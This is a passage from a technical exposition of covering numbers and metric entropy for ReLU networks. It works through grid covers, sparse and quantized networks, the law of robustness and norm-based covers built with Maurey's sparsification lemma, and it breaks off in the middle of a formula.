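where $\|\cdot\|_1$ is the sum of absolute values. In the example the only path has value 4 in both networks, and the bound is correctly zero. For every architecture in their setting, which includes pooling and skip connections but not attention, some pair of distinct weight settings reaches equality on some input.

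The condition on signs makes the inequality harder to use in covers, because one must cover each sign pattern separately and take the union of the covers. This can increase the metric entropy by as much as $\ln2$ per parameter. Gonon and colleagues also report that the generalization bounds they get directly from this inequality are looser than the ones they had already derived from the path norm, the sum of the absolute path values of a single network.

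## Rounding every weight to a grid

The entrywise perturbation lemma gives a cover. If no weight or bias moves by more than $h$, the output moves by at most $L(W+1)^LB^{L-1}h$. We can therefore fix the output error first and solve for $h$. Ou and Bölcskei do this for ReLU networks with inputs in $[0,1]^d$, a single output, at most $L$ layers of width at most $W$, and weights and biases between $-B$ and $B$, where $B\ge1$.

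### The procedure

1. Choose the output error $\varepsilon$.
2. Compute the number of binary digits to keep after the point,
$$b=\Big\lceil \log_2\frac{L(W+1)^LB^{L-1}}{\varepsilon}\Big\rceil ,$$
and use the grid of all multiples of $2^{-b}$ between $-B$ and $B$.
3. Round every weight and bias towards zero to the next grid point.
4. Count the networks whose weights and biases all lie on the grid.

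The third step moves each weight by less than $2^{-b}$, so by the lemma the rounded network stays within $\varepsilon$ of the original on every input. Rounding towards zero also keeps every weight between $-B$ and $B$, so the rounded network belongs to the class and the cover is proper. Rounding to the nearest multiple would save one digit per weight but could push a weight past $B$.

For the count, the grid has at most $2\cdot2^bB+1\le4\cdot2^bB$ points, and a fully connected network has at most $L(W^2+W)\le2W^2L$ weights and biases. For one architecture, the base-2 logarithm of the number of settings is therefore at most $2W^2L\,(b+2+\log_2B)$. Ou and Bölcskei also include all smaller architectures, which raises the factor 2 to 5. Substituting $b$ and simplifying gives, for $\varepsilon<1/2$,

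$$\log_2N(\varepsilon,\mathcal F,\|\cdot\|_\infty)\;\le\;30\,W^2L\,\log_2\frac{(W+1)^LB^L}{\varepsilon},$$

where $\|\cdot\|_\infty$ stands for the uniform distance over the input cube. Much of the constant 30 comes from simplifying the logarithm, and a direct count for a given architecture gives a far smaller number.

The table gives this count for $B=1$ and networks with as many inputs as neurons per hidden layer. Each weight can take $2^{b+1}+1$ values, so storing it takes about $b+1$ bits.

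| Layers $L$ | Width $W$ | Error $\varepsilon$ | Digits $b$ | Weights and biases | Entropy of the cover (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 0.1 | 39 | 40,501 | 1.62 million |
| 5 | 100 | 0.001 | 46 | 40,501 | 1.90 million |
| 5 | 200 | 0.1 | 44 | 161,001 | 7.25 million |
| 10 | 100 | 0.1 | 74 | 91,001 | 6.83 million |

In the first row, the lemma bounds the magnification of a rounding error by a factor of about $5\times10^{10}$. Only the logarithm of this factor enters the entropy, where it accounts for about 36 of the 39 digits per weight. Doubling the width adds five digits per weight but nearly quadruples the number of weights, which enters the entropy as a factor. Doubling the depth roughly doubles both the number of weights and the digits per weight. For fixed $\varepsilon$ and $B$, the entropy therefore grows roughly as $W^2L^2\log W$.

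These numbers are large for a generalization bound. The natural log of the first cover's size is about 1.12 million, so with losses between 0 and 1, the finite-class bound falls below 1 only with more than about 560,000 training examples, even before adding the approximation error. Norm-based covers avoid the factor $W^2L$.

### Bits and parameters

Mao and Xu (2026), in *Do Neural Networks Really Beat the Curse of Dimensionality?*, treat entropy as a storage requirement. Suppose we describe each function in a class with $m$ bits. We can then represent at most $2^m$ functions, so the smallest possible worst-case error is the smallest radius at which $2^m$ balls cover the class. Rounding $p$ parameters to $\tau$ bits each gives one such description, with $m=p\tau$.

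The number of parameters alone does not determine the entropy. Mao and Xu give the example of the functions

$$x\mapsto\theta_1\cos\!\big(\theta_2\cos(\lfloor\theta_3x\rfloor)\big),$$

where $\lfloor\cdot\rfloor$ rounds down to an integer. With only three real parameters, this family can approximate every continuous function on $[0,1]$ as closely as we like. No finite grid on the parameters covers it, because the parameters have unlimited range and arbitrarily small changes in them can change the function completely. The grid cover for networks needs both a bound on the weights and a bound on the effect of changing them.

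### The matching lower bound

Although different weight settings can compute the same function, Ou and Bölcskei prove that rounding wastes at most a constant factor in the entropy. When $W$ and $L$ are both at least 60 and $\varepsilon<1/2$,

$$\log_2N(\varepsilon,\mathcal F,\|\cdot\|_\infty)\;\ge\;c\,W^2L\,\log_2\frac{(W+1)^LB^L}{\varepsilon}$$

for a constant $c>0$ that does not depend on the network. The bound also holds if we measure distance by the average absolute difference over the cube, which is never larger than the uniform distance. Ou and Bölcskei state that their upper bound is not conceptually new, but they know of no earlier explicit lower bounds.

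The size of any $2\varepsilon$-packing is a lower bound on the covering number, so it is enough to find a large one. The problem reduces to networks with one input, because a $d$-input network depends on only one input if the weights on the others are zero. The average distance between two networks that depend on the same single input is the same over the cube as over an interval, so a packing of one-input networks gives an equally large packing of $d$-input networks.

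The next step packs piecewise linear functions. Divide $[0,1]$ into $k$ equal intervals, start each function at 0, and let its value at each later breakpoint be one of the $q+1$ levels $0,E/q,2E/q,\ldots,E$. There are $(q+1)^k$ such functions. If two of them first differ at some breakpoint, then over the interval just before it their difference grows linearly from 0 to at least $E/q$. This triangle alone has area at least $E/(2qk)$. Choosing $q$ so that the area exceeds $2\varepsilon$ gives a packing with

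$$\log_2 M(2\varepsilon)\;\ge\;k\log_2\frac{E}{8\varepsilon k}.$$

Ou and Bölcskei then use an earlier construction to show that a network with about half of the available layers and all weights at most 1 can compute every such function with $k$ proportional to $W^2L$, provided the height $E$ is very small, of order $k^{-10}$. The number of free values is then proportional to the number of weights.

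The last step uses the remaining layers to rescale the functions. Each extra layer can multiply the output by about half its width times $B$, and raising the weights in the earlier layers from 1 to $B$ contributes another factor of $B$ per layer. The height $E$ therefore grows exponentially in $L$, so $\log_2(E/\varepsilon)$ is of order $L\log_2(BW)+\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$. Multiplying this by $k$ gives the theorem.

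The proof also shows why the factor $(W+1)^L$ appears inside the logarithm. With $W=L=60$ and $B=1$, the networks in the packing reach outputs above $10^{29}$. A fixed-radius cover has to distinguish functions over this whole range, so a sharper perturbation lemma could not remove the factor.

The two bounds grow at the same rate, but their values are far apart. For $W=L=60$, $B=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the packing gives a lower bound on the entropy of about 770 bits, while the grid cover gives an upper bound of about 79 million bits. The constants in the two theorems differ by a factor of nearly three billion. Ou and Bölcskei chose them to keep the proof simple and say that they can be improved. The five- and ten-layer networks in the table are too shallow for the lower bound to apply.

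The lower bound also limits how few bits can be used to store each weight. Suppose the weights must come from a finite set of values, spaced in any way, and every network in the class must be approximated within $\kappa<1/8$ by a network with such weights. Ou and Bölcskei show that the number of bits per weight must then be at least a constant times $\log_2((W+1)^LB^L/\kappa)$. An evenly spaced grid achieves this up to a constant factor, so uneven spacing can reduce the number of bits by at most a constant factor. The bound is for the hardest network in the class, and much coarser rounding may be enough for a particular trained network.

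### Sparse and quantized networks

If only $s$ of the weights and biases are nonzero, a description of the network has to record their positions as well as their values. There are at most $T^s$ ways to choose $s$ positions out of $T$, so the positions add at most $s\ln T$ to the entropy. Schmidt-Hieber (2017), in *Nonparametric regression using deep neural networks with ReLU activation function*, proved an upper bound of this kind for weights of magnitude at most 1. In the notation used here it is

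$$\ln N(\varepsilon,\mathcal F_s,\|\cdot\|_\infty)\;\le\;(s+1)\,\ln\frac{2LV^2}{\varepsilon},$$

where $\mathcal F_s$ is the class of $s$-sparse networks and $V$ is the product of all the layer widths, input and output included, after adding 1 to each. One factor of $V$ accounts for the sensitivity to rounding and the other for the positions. With 1,000 nonzero weights in the five-layer network of width 100, the bound at $\varepsilon=0.1$ is about 75,000 bits, or 5 percent of the entropy of the full grid cover. Schmidt-Hieber also removes the hidden widths from the bound: a network with $s$ nonzero weights can make use of at most $s$ neurons in a layer, so $s$ can take the place of each hidden width. Anthony and Bartlett's 1999 book contains a related covering bound.

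Ou and Bölcskei extend the upper bound to larger weights. Their entropy bound for sparse networks is a constant times

$$\min\{s,W^2L\}\,\log_2\frac{(W+1)^LB^L}{\varepsilon}.$$

Their lower bound has the same form, but the width inside the logarithm drops to about $\sqrt{s/L}$ when that is smaller than $W$. It requires $W$ and $L$ to be at least 60 and $s$ to be at least a constant times $d^2L$. These results assume sparsity and don't address whether training produces weights sparse enough to help.

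For quantized networks, suppose every weight is a multiple of $2^{-b}$ with magnitude below $2^{a+1}$, where $b$ is now the precision of the stored weights. The class is finite and so covers itself, which limits the entropy to a constant times $W^2L(a+b)$ at any radius. Ou and Bölcskei show that the entropy is of order

$$W^2L\,\min\Big\{a+b,\ \log_2\frac{(W+1)^L2^{aL}}{\varepsilon}\Big\},$$

with the lower bound again restricted to sufficiently large networks. At large radii the class behaves as if its weights were real numbers, and at small radii the entropy stops growing. The formula puts the change at $\varepsilon=(W+1)^L2^{aL}/2^{a+b}$. For five layers of width 100 with 16-bit weights ($a=1$, $b=13$), this is about 20 million, far above any useful output error. The 40,501 weights then give an entropy of at most 648,000 bits, compared with 1.62 million for the grid cover at $\varepsilon=0.1$.

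### Estimating Lipschitz functions

The grid cover is precise enough to give optimal rates in regression. Suppose the data are noisy values $y_i=g(x_i)+\sigma\xi_i$ of an unknown function $g$ on $[0,1]$ with values in $[-1,1]$ and Lipschitz constant at most 1, where the $\xi_i$ are independent standard Gaussians. Ou and Bölcskei fit a ReLU network by least squares and clip its output to $[-1,1]$. If some network in the class approximates $g$ to within $\varepsilon$, the expected squared error of the fitted network is at most a constant (depending on $\sigma$) times

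$$\varepsilon^2+\frac{\log_2N(\varepsilon^2,\mathcal F,\|\cdot\|_\infty)+1}{n}.$$

A larger class reduces the approximation error but raises the entropy. Ou and Bölcskei keep the width fixed, limit the weights to magnitude 1, and let the depth $L$ grow as $n^{1/6}$. The approximation error falls as $L^{-2}$, so its square is of order $n^{-2/3}$. The entropy grows as $L^2$, or $n^{1/3}$, so the entropy divided by $n$ is also of order $n^{-2/3}$.

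No estimator can achieve a faster rate. The best earlier bound for very deep networks of this kind, which also covered smoother functions and more inputs, had an extra factor of $(\log n)^6$, or about seven million for a million examples with natural logarithms. The earlier argument allowed arbitrarily large weights and bounded the networks' complexity through their VC dimension. The improvement comes from an approximation theorem that needs only weights of magnitude at most 1, which makes the class small enough to cover. Like many results in this literature, this one assumes that training finds the least-squares minimum.

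At constant depth, weights can grow with the required accuracy without worsening these rates. *Smoothness Adaptivity in Constant-Depth Neural Networks* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) approximates smooth functions by networks of six or seven layers with smooth activations. The weights may grow as a power of $1/\varepsilon$, which changes the logarithm in the entropy by only a constant factor. The paper obtains optimal estimation rates up to logarithmic factors, without the sparse weights that Schmidt-Hieber's analysis requires.

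### Dividing out permutations

The neurons of a hidden layer of width $W$ have $W!$ orderings that all give the same function, and the grid cover counts nearly all of them separately. Shen (2023), in *Exploring the Complexity of Deep Neural Networks through Functional Equivalence*, keeps only the ordering that puts each layer's biases in descending order. This divides Shen's bound on the covering number by the product of the factorials of the hidden widths. For a single hidden layer of 128 neurons, the bound shrinks by a factor of about $10^{215}$.

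Rounding to the grid never reverses the order of two biases, so sorted biases stay sorted. With $G$ grid points there are $\binom{G+W-1}{W}$ sorted lists of $W$ biases, which is close to $G^W/W!$ when $G$ is much larger than $W^2$. This approximation applies to the five-layer network of width 100, where $G$ is about $10^{12}$ and $W^2$ is 10,000.

The entropy barely changes, because it is a logarithm. A factor of $100!$ saves 525 bits, so the four hidden layers save about 2,100 of the 1.62 million bits, or 0.13 percent. Permutations save an amount of order $LW\log W$, while the entropy is at least of order $W^2L^2\log W$ where the lower bound applies. The share saved therefore shrinks as $1/(WL)$, which is consistent with the matching lower bound. Because that bound is on the number of distinct functions, it also limits what any other symmetry can save, known or unknown. Sign flips in tanh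 networks, for example, save one bit per hidden neuron.

Permutations reduce the entropy by a larger fraction when each neuron has few weights. With one input, one hidden layer of 128 ReLU neurons, weights up to 1 and $\varepsilon=0.1$, Shen's bound gives an entropy of about 5,900 bits before the reduction, and permutations reduce it by 716 bits, or 12 percent. Shen acknowledges that the bounds still scale with the number of parameters and can be vacuous for heavily overparameterized networks.

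### The law of robustness

Grid covers can also show what small networks cannot do. About $n$ parameters are generally enough to fit $n$ labels. In *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, Bubeck and Sellke (2021) prove that a model needs about $nd$ parameters to fit noisy data with a smooth function, meaning one with a small Lipschitz constant. Here $d$ is the input dimension.

They assume that the input distribution satisfies isoperimetry, which means that smooth functions are nearly constant on most inputs. For a function $f$ with Lipschitz constant $K$,

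$$P\big(|f(x)-\mathbb E f|\ge t\big)\le2\exp\!\Big(-\frac{dt^2}{2cK^2}\Big)$$

for some constant $c$. The uniform distribution on a sphere is one example.

Suppose the labels are random signs, and fix one function $f$ before seeing the data. Because $f$ stays close to its mean, it can come near only one of the values 1 and $-1$ on a typical input. It takes the other value with probability at most about $\exp(-d/K^2)$, ignoring constants. Roughly half the labels have each sign, so $f$ fits all $n$ of them with probability at most about $\exp(-nd/K^2)$. By the union bound, the probability that some function in a list of $N$ fits the data is at most

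$$N\exp(-nd/K^2)=\exp\!\Big(\ln N-\frac{nd}{K^2}\Big).$$

A fit is therefore very unlikely unless $K$ is at least of order $\sqrt{nd/\ln N}$. For a class with $p$ bounded parameters, a grid gives $\ln N$ of order $p$ up to logarithmic factors.

The full theorem allows general bounded labels and approximate fits. Let $\sigma^2$ be the average variance of a label given its input. With high probability, every function in the class whose mean squared training error is at most $\sigma^2-\eta$ has a Lipschitz constant of at least order $(\eta/\sigma)\sqrt{nd/p}$, up to logarithmic factors. With $L$ layers, the logarithm of the sensitivity to the weights grows in proportion to $L$, so the bound becomes $\sqrt{nd/(Lp)}$ for fixed $\eta$ and $\sigma$. If the product of the layers' spectral norms (counting norms below 1 as 1) stays below $S$, then $\ln S$ replaces $L$.

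The law also constrains sparse networks. If only $s$ of the $p$ parameters are nonzero, the position count above replaces $p$ with $s\ln p$. Bubeck and Sellke conclude that distilling a large network into a small one can improve the trade-off by at most a logarithmic factor, unless the large network is exponentially large. The law is close to the best possible, because a sum of $n$ bumps, one at each training input, fits well-separated data smoothly with $n(d+1)$ parameters.

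Bubeck and Sellke also compare the law with experiments on MNIST, 60,000 images of handwritten digits. Assuming an effective dimension of 15 to 150, they predict that a robust model needs one to ten million parameters. In the experiments, robust accuracy rose sharply at about 200,000 parameters and kept improving up to about three million. They call the comparison highly speculative, since it depends on rough estimates of the dimension and the noise, and the experiments measured accuracy on perturbed test images, whereas the law concerns training error and the Lipschitz constant.

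Without assuming isoperimetry, Wu, Huang and Zhang (2022) prove a lower bound of order $\sqrt{n/p}$ for arbitrary data in a bounded region in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*. This is weaker than the bound under isoperimetry by a factor of $\sqrt d$. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) relaxes other assumptions, for instance by allowing vector-valued outputs and dependent samples. Its proofs still need a tail bound strong enough to outweigh the entropy of a finite set of parameters.

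### Two-layer networks with arbitrary weights

These grids all require bounded weights. If the weights can be arbitrarily large, the grid has infinitely many points, and the covering number in the uniform distance is infinite. Ou and Bölcskei show that clipping the outputs to $[-1,1]$ makes the entropy finite in the mean-square distance, at most of order $W^2L^2\log(WL)\log(1/\varepsilon)$. Their proof uses a quantity related to the VC dimension instead of a grid.

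Bubeck and Sellke prove that the law of robustness requires a bound on the weights for networks with three or more layers. This left open the two-layer case, where Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj had conjectured that a network of $m$ neurons that fits $n$ noisy labels has a Lipschitz constant of at least order $\sqrt{n/m}$, however large its weights. In July 2026, Shmalo proved this in *A Law of Robustness for Two-Layer Neural Networks with Arbitrary Weights* for all continuous piecewise linear activations, including ReLU, up to the square root of a logarithmic factor. The proof covers inputs drawn from a Gaussian distribution or from the uniform distribution on a sphere in at least three dimensions.

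The proof covers the functions themselves instead of the weights. Shmalo first rewrites a two-layer ReLU network as

$$f(x)=\langle v,x\rangle+c_0+\sum_j\alpha_j\,\mathrm{ReLU}(\langle u_j,x\rangle-t_j),$$

where each $u_j$ has length 1 and every term bends the function along a different hyperplane. Many large weights disappear at this stage. For instance, $10^6\,\mathrm{ReLU}(10^{-6}x)$ becomes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ with coefficient 1, and two neurons with the same hyperplane and coefficients 1,000 and $-999$ merge into one.

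The remaining coefficients can be large only if the function is steep. At a typical point on one of the hyperplanes, every other term is locally linear, so the slope across the hyperplane jumps by exactly $|\alpha_j|$. A function with Lipschitz constant $K$ has slopes between $-K$ and $K$, so $|\alpha_j|\le2K$. (On a sphere the bound has an extra factor that depends on $t_j$.) The bound also applies to two large coefficients of opposite sign. For example, the function $10^6\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-10^6\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-10^{-6})$ never exceeds 1, but its slope between the two bends is $10^6$.

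The rewritten parameters therefore lie in a bounded set that depends on $K$, $m$ and $d$, but not on the original weights. A grid on this set gives an entropy of order $md$ up to logarithms. Comparing this with the $nd/K^2$ from the union bound cancels $d$ and leaves $\sqrt{n/m}$. The coefficient bound fails on a circle, where each bend consists of only two points and several bends can cancel. Smooth activations also need a different argument, because the Lipschitz constant of $(\tanh(x+h)-\tanh(x))/h$ stays bounded as $h$ shrinks, while the output weights $1/h$ grow without limit. The conjecture remains open for such activations for most widths, as does the version without the logarithm for ReLU.

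## Covering a weight matrix by what it does to the data

A norm-based cover approximates a layer's outputs on the $n$ training inputs instead of its weights, so it can use far fewer matrices than a grid.

### From the matrix to its outputs

Let the rows of a matrix $X$ be the $n$ inputs to a layer, with one column for each of the $d$ input coordinates. The layer has $m$ neurons. In this section each neuron's incoming weights form a column of the $d\times m$ matrix $A$ (the transpose of the earlier convention), so $XA$ contains the output of every neuron on every example before the activation. The set to cover is

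$$\{XA:\ \|A\|_{2,1}\le a\},$$

where $\|A\|_{2,1}$ is the sum of the Euclidean lengths of the columns. We measure the distance between $XA$ and $X\hat A$ in the Frobenius norm, which is $\sqrt n$ times the root-mean-square distance $d_n$. We write $b$ for the Frobenius norm of $X$.

Weight matrices $A$ that are far apart can give the same product $XA$. If a pixel is black in every training image, its column in $X$ is zero, and changing the weights on that pixel does not change $XA$. If two input coordinates agree on every example, only the sum of a neuron's two weights on them matters. Even when neither of these happens, a matrix with a hundred large weights can give nearly the same outputs as one with a million small weights.

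### Maurey's sparsification lemma

The last claim follows from a lemma of Bernard Maurey's, which Gilles Pisier published in 1980. Let $U=\sum_i\alpha_iV_i$ be a combination of vectors with nonnegative coefficients, and let $\beta=\sum_i\alpha_i$. For every positive integer $k$, we can pick $k$ of the vectors, possibly with repeats, so that

$$\Big\|U-\frac{\beta}{k}\sum_{t=1}^kV_{i_t}\Big\|^2\le\frac{\beta^2}{k}\max_i\|V_i\|^2 .$$

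When $\beta=1$, $U$ is in the convex hull of the vectors, and the lemma approximates it by the plain average of $k$ vertices. Neither the dimension of the space nor the total number of vertices appears in the bound.

The proof treats the coefficients as probabilities. Draw $W_1,\ldots,W_k$ independently, each equal to $\beta V_i$ with probability $\alpha_i/\beta$. The mean of each draw is $\sum_i(\alpha_i/\beta)\,\beta V_i=U$. Let $\overline W$ be the average of the draws. Expanding the square gives

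$$\mathbb E\|\overline W-U\|^2=\frac1{k^2}\sum_t\mathbb E\|W_t-U\|^2+\frac1{k^2}\sum_{t\ne s}\mathbb E\langle W_t-U,\,W_s-U\rangle .$$

The terms in the second sum are zero, because the draws are independent and each $W_t-U$ has mean zero. The first sum has $k$ equal terms, so

$$\mathbb E\|\overline W-U\|^2=\frac1k\big(\mathbb E\|W_1\|^2-\|U\|^2\big)\le\frac{\beta^2}{k}\max_i\|V_i\|^2 .$$

At least one outcome of the draws has an error no larger than the average, and that outcome supplies the $k$ vectors.

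The rate $1/k$ for the squared distance is the best possible in general. Let $U$ be the average of $D$ perpendicular unit vectors. Any average of $k$ of them, with or without repeats, has squared distance at least $1/k-1/D$ from $U$. With a million vectors and $k=100$, the distance is at least 0.09999, and the lemma guarantees that some average is within 0.1.

The selection has to depend on $U$. If the same 100 vectors had to serve for every target, with any coefficients, at least one of the million unit vectors would lie at a squared distance of at least $1-100/10^6$ from all their combinations, so the worst error would be nearly 1. Baxter and Bartlett (2025), in *A result relating convex n-widths to covering numbers*, study approximation by fixed elements whose coefficients have absolute values summing to at most 1. They prove that the number of elements needed for error $\varepsilon$ equals,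 to within one, the smallest $\varepsilon$-covering number among all sets whose convex hull contains the class. A cover is not restricted to fixed elements, because its list can include a separate selection for each target.

### Building the cover

Bartlett and colleagues apply Maurey's lemma to a whole weight matrix, adapting a rescaling that Zhang (2002) used for single linear predictors in *Covering Number Bounds of Certain Regularized Linear Function Classes*. Let $c_i$ be column $i$ of $X$, which holds the values of input coordinate $i$ on all the examples. We can ignore zero columns.

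1. Split the product into one term per weight. Let $E_{ij}$ be the $d\times m$ matrix with a 1 in position $(i,j)$ and zeros elsewhere. Then $XA=\sum_{i,j}A_{ij}\,XE_{ij}$, and $XE_{ij}$ has $c_i$ as its column $j$ and zeros elsewhere.
2. Rescale each term to length 1 by setting $V_{ij}=XE_{ij}/\|c_i\|$. This gives $XA=\sum_{i,j}A_{ij}\|c_i\|\,V_{ij}$.
3. Bound the sum of the absolute coefficients. The squared lengths of the columns $c_i$ add up to $b^2$, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the coefficients of neuron $j$ sum to at most $b$ times the length of its weight vector. Over all neurons the total is at most $ab$.
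4. Take the $2dm$ matrices $V_{ij}$ and $-V_{ij}$ as vertices, so that all coefficients can be nonnegative. If they sum to less than $ab$, add equal amounts of some $V_{ij}$ and $-V_{ij}$, which cancel.
5. Apply Maurey's lemma with $\beta=ab$ and $k=\lceil a^2b^2/\varepsilon^2\rceil$. Some average of $k$ vertices, multiplied by $ab$, lies within $\varepsilon$ of $XA$.
6. Count the possible samples. There are at most $(2dm)^k$ sequences of $k$ vertices.

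The metric entropy is therefore at most

$$\ln N\le\Big\lceil\frac{a^2b^2}{\varepsilon^2}\Big\rceil\ln(2dm).$$

Suppose a neuron has weights 0.6 and 0.8 on two input coordinates whose columns have lengths 6 and 8. Then $a=1$ and $b=10$. The coefficients are $0.6\times6=3.6$ and $0.8\times8=6.4$, so the sampling picks the first coordinate with probability 36 percent and the second with probability 64 percent. If 100 draws pick the first coordinate 36 times and the second 64 times, the approximating matrix has the original weights. In a large layer, most weights are never drawn, and the approximating matrix has at most $k$ nonzero entries.

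The cover can also be centred on a reference matrix $M$. Since $XA=XM+X(A-M)$, adding $XM$ to every member of a cover for the products $X(A-M)$ gives a cover of the same size for the products $XA$. The number $a$ then bounds the norm of $A-M$ instead of the norm of $A$.

Bartlett and colleagues state the lemma for proper covers, but the matrices on the list can exceed the norm limit. Suppose $X$ is the $2\times2$ identity, there is one neuron, and $a=1$. The products then fill a disc of radius 1, while the vertices, after multiplication by $ab=\sqrt2$, are the corners of a square around the disc. With $k=1$ the list consists of these four corners, which all lie outside the class. Moving the centres into the class doubles the radius, so a proper cover at radius $\varepsilon$ needs up to four times the entropy. *On Measuring Excess Capacity in Neural Networks* (Graf, Zeng and colleagues, 2022)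 gives another reason for this correction, which is that layers in the network proof must also satisfy a limit on the spectral norm. Doubling the radius once fixes both problems.

Graf and colleagues also observe that the network proof drops the rounding up in $\lceil a^2b^2/\varepsilon^2\rceil$. This matters little, because the zero matrix alone is a cover when $\varepsilon\ge ab$, and at smaller radii rounding up at most doubles $a^2b^2/\varepsilon^2$.

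### Where the width goes

The number of draws depends on the norms and the radius. The size of the matrix affects only how many bits we need to record which vertex each draw selected. Each draw takes about 21 bits for a $1{,}000\times1{,}000$ matrix (one for the sign, ten for the input coordinate and ten for the neuron) and about 28 bits for a $10{,}000\times10{,}000$ matrix.

Suppose $ab=10$ and $\varepsilon=1$, so the tolerance is a tenth of the largest possible norm of the outputs. Then $k=100$, and the entropy is at most $100\ln(2\times10^6)\approx1{,}450$ for the smaller matrix and $100\ln(2\times10^8)\approx1{,}910$ for the larger. A grid cover must specify every weight, a million in the first matrix and a hundred million in the second, so even at one bit per weight its entropy would be about 690,000 and 69 million. This comparison holds $ab$ fixed, although in practice the (2,1) norm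 may grow with width.

If the inputs have root-mean-square length $r$ and the tolerance in the distance $d_n$ is $\eta$, then $b=r\sqrt n$ and $\varepsilon=\eta\sqrt n$. The factors of $n$ cancel, so the number of draws is $a^2r^2/\eta^2$, rounded up, which does not depend on the sample size for fixed $a$, $r$ and $\eta$.

### Why the (2,1) norm

Suppose we know only that the Frobenius norm of $A$ is at most $a_F$. A matrix with $m$ columns has a (2,1) norm of at most $\sqrt m$ times its Frobenius norm, so the entropy bound becomes

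$$\Big\lceil\frac{m\,a_F^2b^2}{\varepsilon^2}\Big\rceil\ln(2dm),$$

and the width is no longer confined to the logarithm. For a given matrix, the (2,1) version is never worse. The two versions agree when all neurons have weight vectors of the same length, and the (2,1) version needs up to $m$ times fewer draws when one neuron has nearly all the weight.

The extra factor reflects a real difference in size between the two classes. Let $X$ be the identity, so that $XA=A$ and $b^2=d$. The matrices of Frobenius norm at most 1 form a ball in $dm$ dimensions. Comparing volumes shows that a cover at radius $1/2$ needs at least $2^{dm}$ members. For $d=m=1{,}000$, the entropy is therefore at least 693,000. For matrices of (2,1) norm at most 1, the lemma bounds the entropy at the same radius by $4d\ln(2dm)\approx58{,}000$. If a thousand neurons have equally long weight vectors, each can have length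 0.032 in the Frobenius class but only 0.001 in the (2,1) class.

Covering the whole matrix at once also helps. If we covered each neuron separately and gave each an equal share of the squared error, we would need $m\,a_F^2b^2/\varepsilon^2$ draws in total, as in the Frobenius version. Sampling from the whole matrix gives more draws to neurons with longer weight vectors, and the shares can differ from one matrix to the next.

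In an earlier draft, Bartlett and colleagues used the sum of all absolute weights, which is never smaller than the (2,1) norm and can exceed it by a factor of $\sqrt d$. They report that swapping these norms, or using the Frobenius norm, made a negligible difference in their experiments on trained networks.

### Counting the same samples without their order

The average of a sample depends on how often each vertex appears and not on the order of the draws, so $(2dm)^k$ counts most averages many times. With $p=dm$ parameters, the number of ways to distribute $k$ draws over $2p$ vertices is the binomial coefficient

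$$\binom{k+2p-1}{2p-1}.$$

Graf and colleagues bound this number in two ways. It is at most $(2p)^k$, the number of ordered sequences. It is also at most $(1+k)^{2p-1}$, because each of the first $2p-1$ vertices appears between 0 and $k$ times and those frequencies determine the last one. Therefore

$$\ln N\le\min\big\{\,k\ln(2p),\ (2p-1)\ln(1+k)\,\big\},\qquad k=\Big\lceil\frac{a^2b^2}{\varepsilon^2}\Big\rceil .$$

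The expression $k\ln(2p)$ is the earlier norm-based bound. The bound $(2p-1)\ln(1+k)$ grows like the entropy of a grid cover, linearly with the number of parameters and only logarithmically with the norms. Graf and colleagues prove both bounds for convolutional layers, which include fully connected layers as a special case.

The two bounds are equal at $k=2p-1$ draws, which corresponds to a radius of roughly $ab/\sqrt{2p}$. The norm-based bound is smaller above that radius, where fewer draws are needed, and the parameter-based bound is smaller below it. With $ab=10$, this radius is $\varepsilon\approx0.007$ for the $1{,}000\times1{,}000$ matrix and $\varepsilon\approx0.0007$ for the $10{,}000\times10{,}000$ matrix. The table gives the entropy bounds for the smaller matrix.

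| Radius $\varepsilon$ | Draws $k$ | Norm-based bound | Parameter-based bound | Logarithm of the binomial coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1,450 | 9.2 million | 1,090 |
| 0.1 | 10,000 | 145,000 | 18.4 million | 63,000 |
| 0.01 | 1 million | 14.5 million | 27.6 million | 1.9 million |
| 0.001 | 100 million | 1.45 billion | 36.8 million | 9.8 million |

Each tenfold reduction in the radius multiplies the norm-based bound by 100 but adds only about 9.2 million to the parameter-based bound. Both are loose near the crossover: at $\varepsilon=0.01$, the smaller is more than seven times the logarithm of the exact count, because the norm-based bound counts every reordering of a million draws as a new sample.

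### Covers that hold on every example

The covers so far control the sum of squared errors over the sample, so the error can be concentrated on a few examples. Zhang also bounds covering numbers in a stricter distance, the largest error on any training example. Suppose a single linear predictor $x\mapsto\langle w,x\rangle$ has $\|w\|\le a$, and every training input has length at most $r$. Using Maurey's lemma with radius $\varepsilon$ for the whole sample could then require a number of draws proportional to $n$, because $b$ can be as large as $r\sqrt n$.

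Zhang compares Maurey's lemma with a method based on mistake bounds from online learning, which limit how often an algorithm has to correct itself. A simplified version of the idea goes as follows. Start with $\hat w=0$. If the predictions of $w$ and $\hat w$ differ by more than $\varepsilon$ on some training input $x_i$, add or subtract $(\varepsilon/r^2)\,x_i$, whichever moves the prediction of $\hat w$ towards that of $w$. The squared distance $\|w-\hat w\|^2$ then changes by

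$$-\frac{2\varepsilon}{r^2}\,|\langle w-\hat w,x_i\rangle|+\frac{\varepsilon^2}{r^4}\|x_i\|^2<-\frac{\varepsilon^2}{r^2}.$$

The squared distance starts at no more than $a^2$ and cannot become negative, so the process stops after fewer than $a^2r^2/\varepsilon^2$ corrections. At that point $\hat w$ agrees with $w$ to within $\varepsilon$ on every training input.

To reconstruct $\hat w$ we need only the sequence of examples and signs. Each step has $2n$ possible corrections, plus the option of stopping, so the entropy in this distance is at most

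$$\frac{a^2r^2}{\varepsilon^2}\ln(2n+1).$$

The bound no longer depends on the input dimension, because each correction corresponds to a training example instead of an input coordinate. Zhang's theorem has the same leading factor, but its constants are larger and its logarithm also depends on $ar/\varepsilon$. With $a=r=1$, $\varepsilon=0.1$ and 10,000 examples, the simplified bound is about 990. Maurey's lemma gives 760 for a root-mean-square error of 0.1 in 1,000 dimensions, so controlling the error on every example makes the bound only about 30% larger here.

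*Norm-based generalisation bounds for multi-class convolutional neural networks* extends Zhang's result to matrices. For a fully connected layer whose weight matrix has (2,1) norm at most $a$, the entropy is at most

$$\frac{64a^2r^2}{\varepsilon^2}\log_2\Big[\Big(\frac{8ar}{\varepsilon}+7\Big)mn\Big],$$

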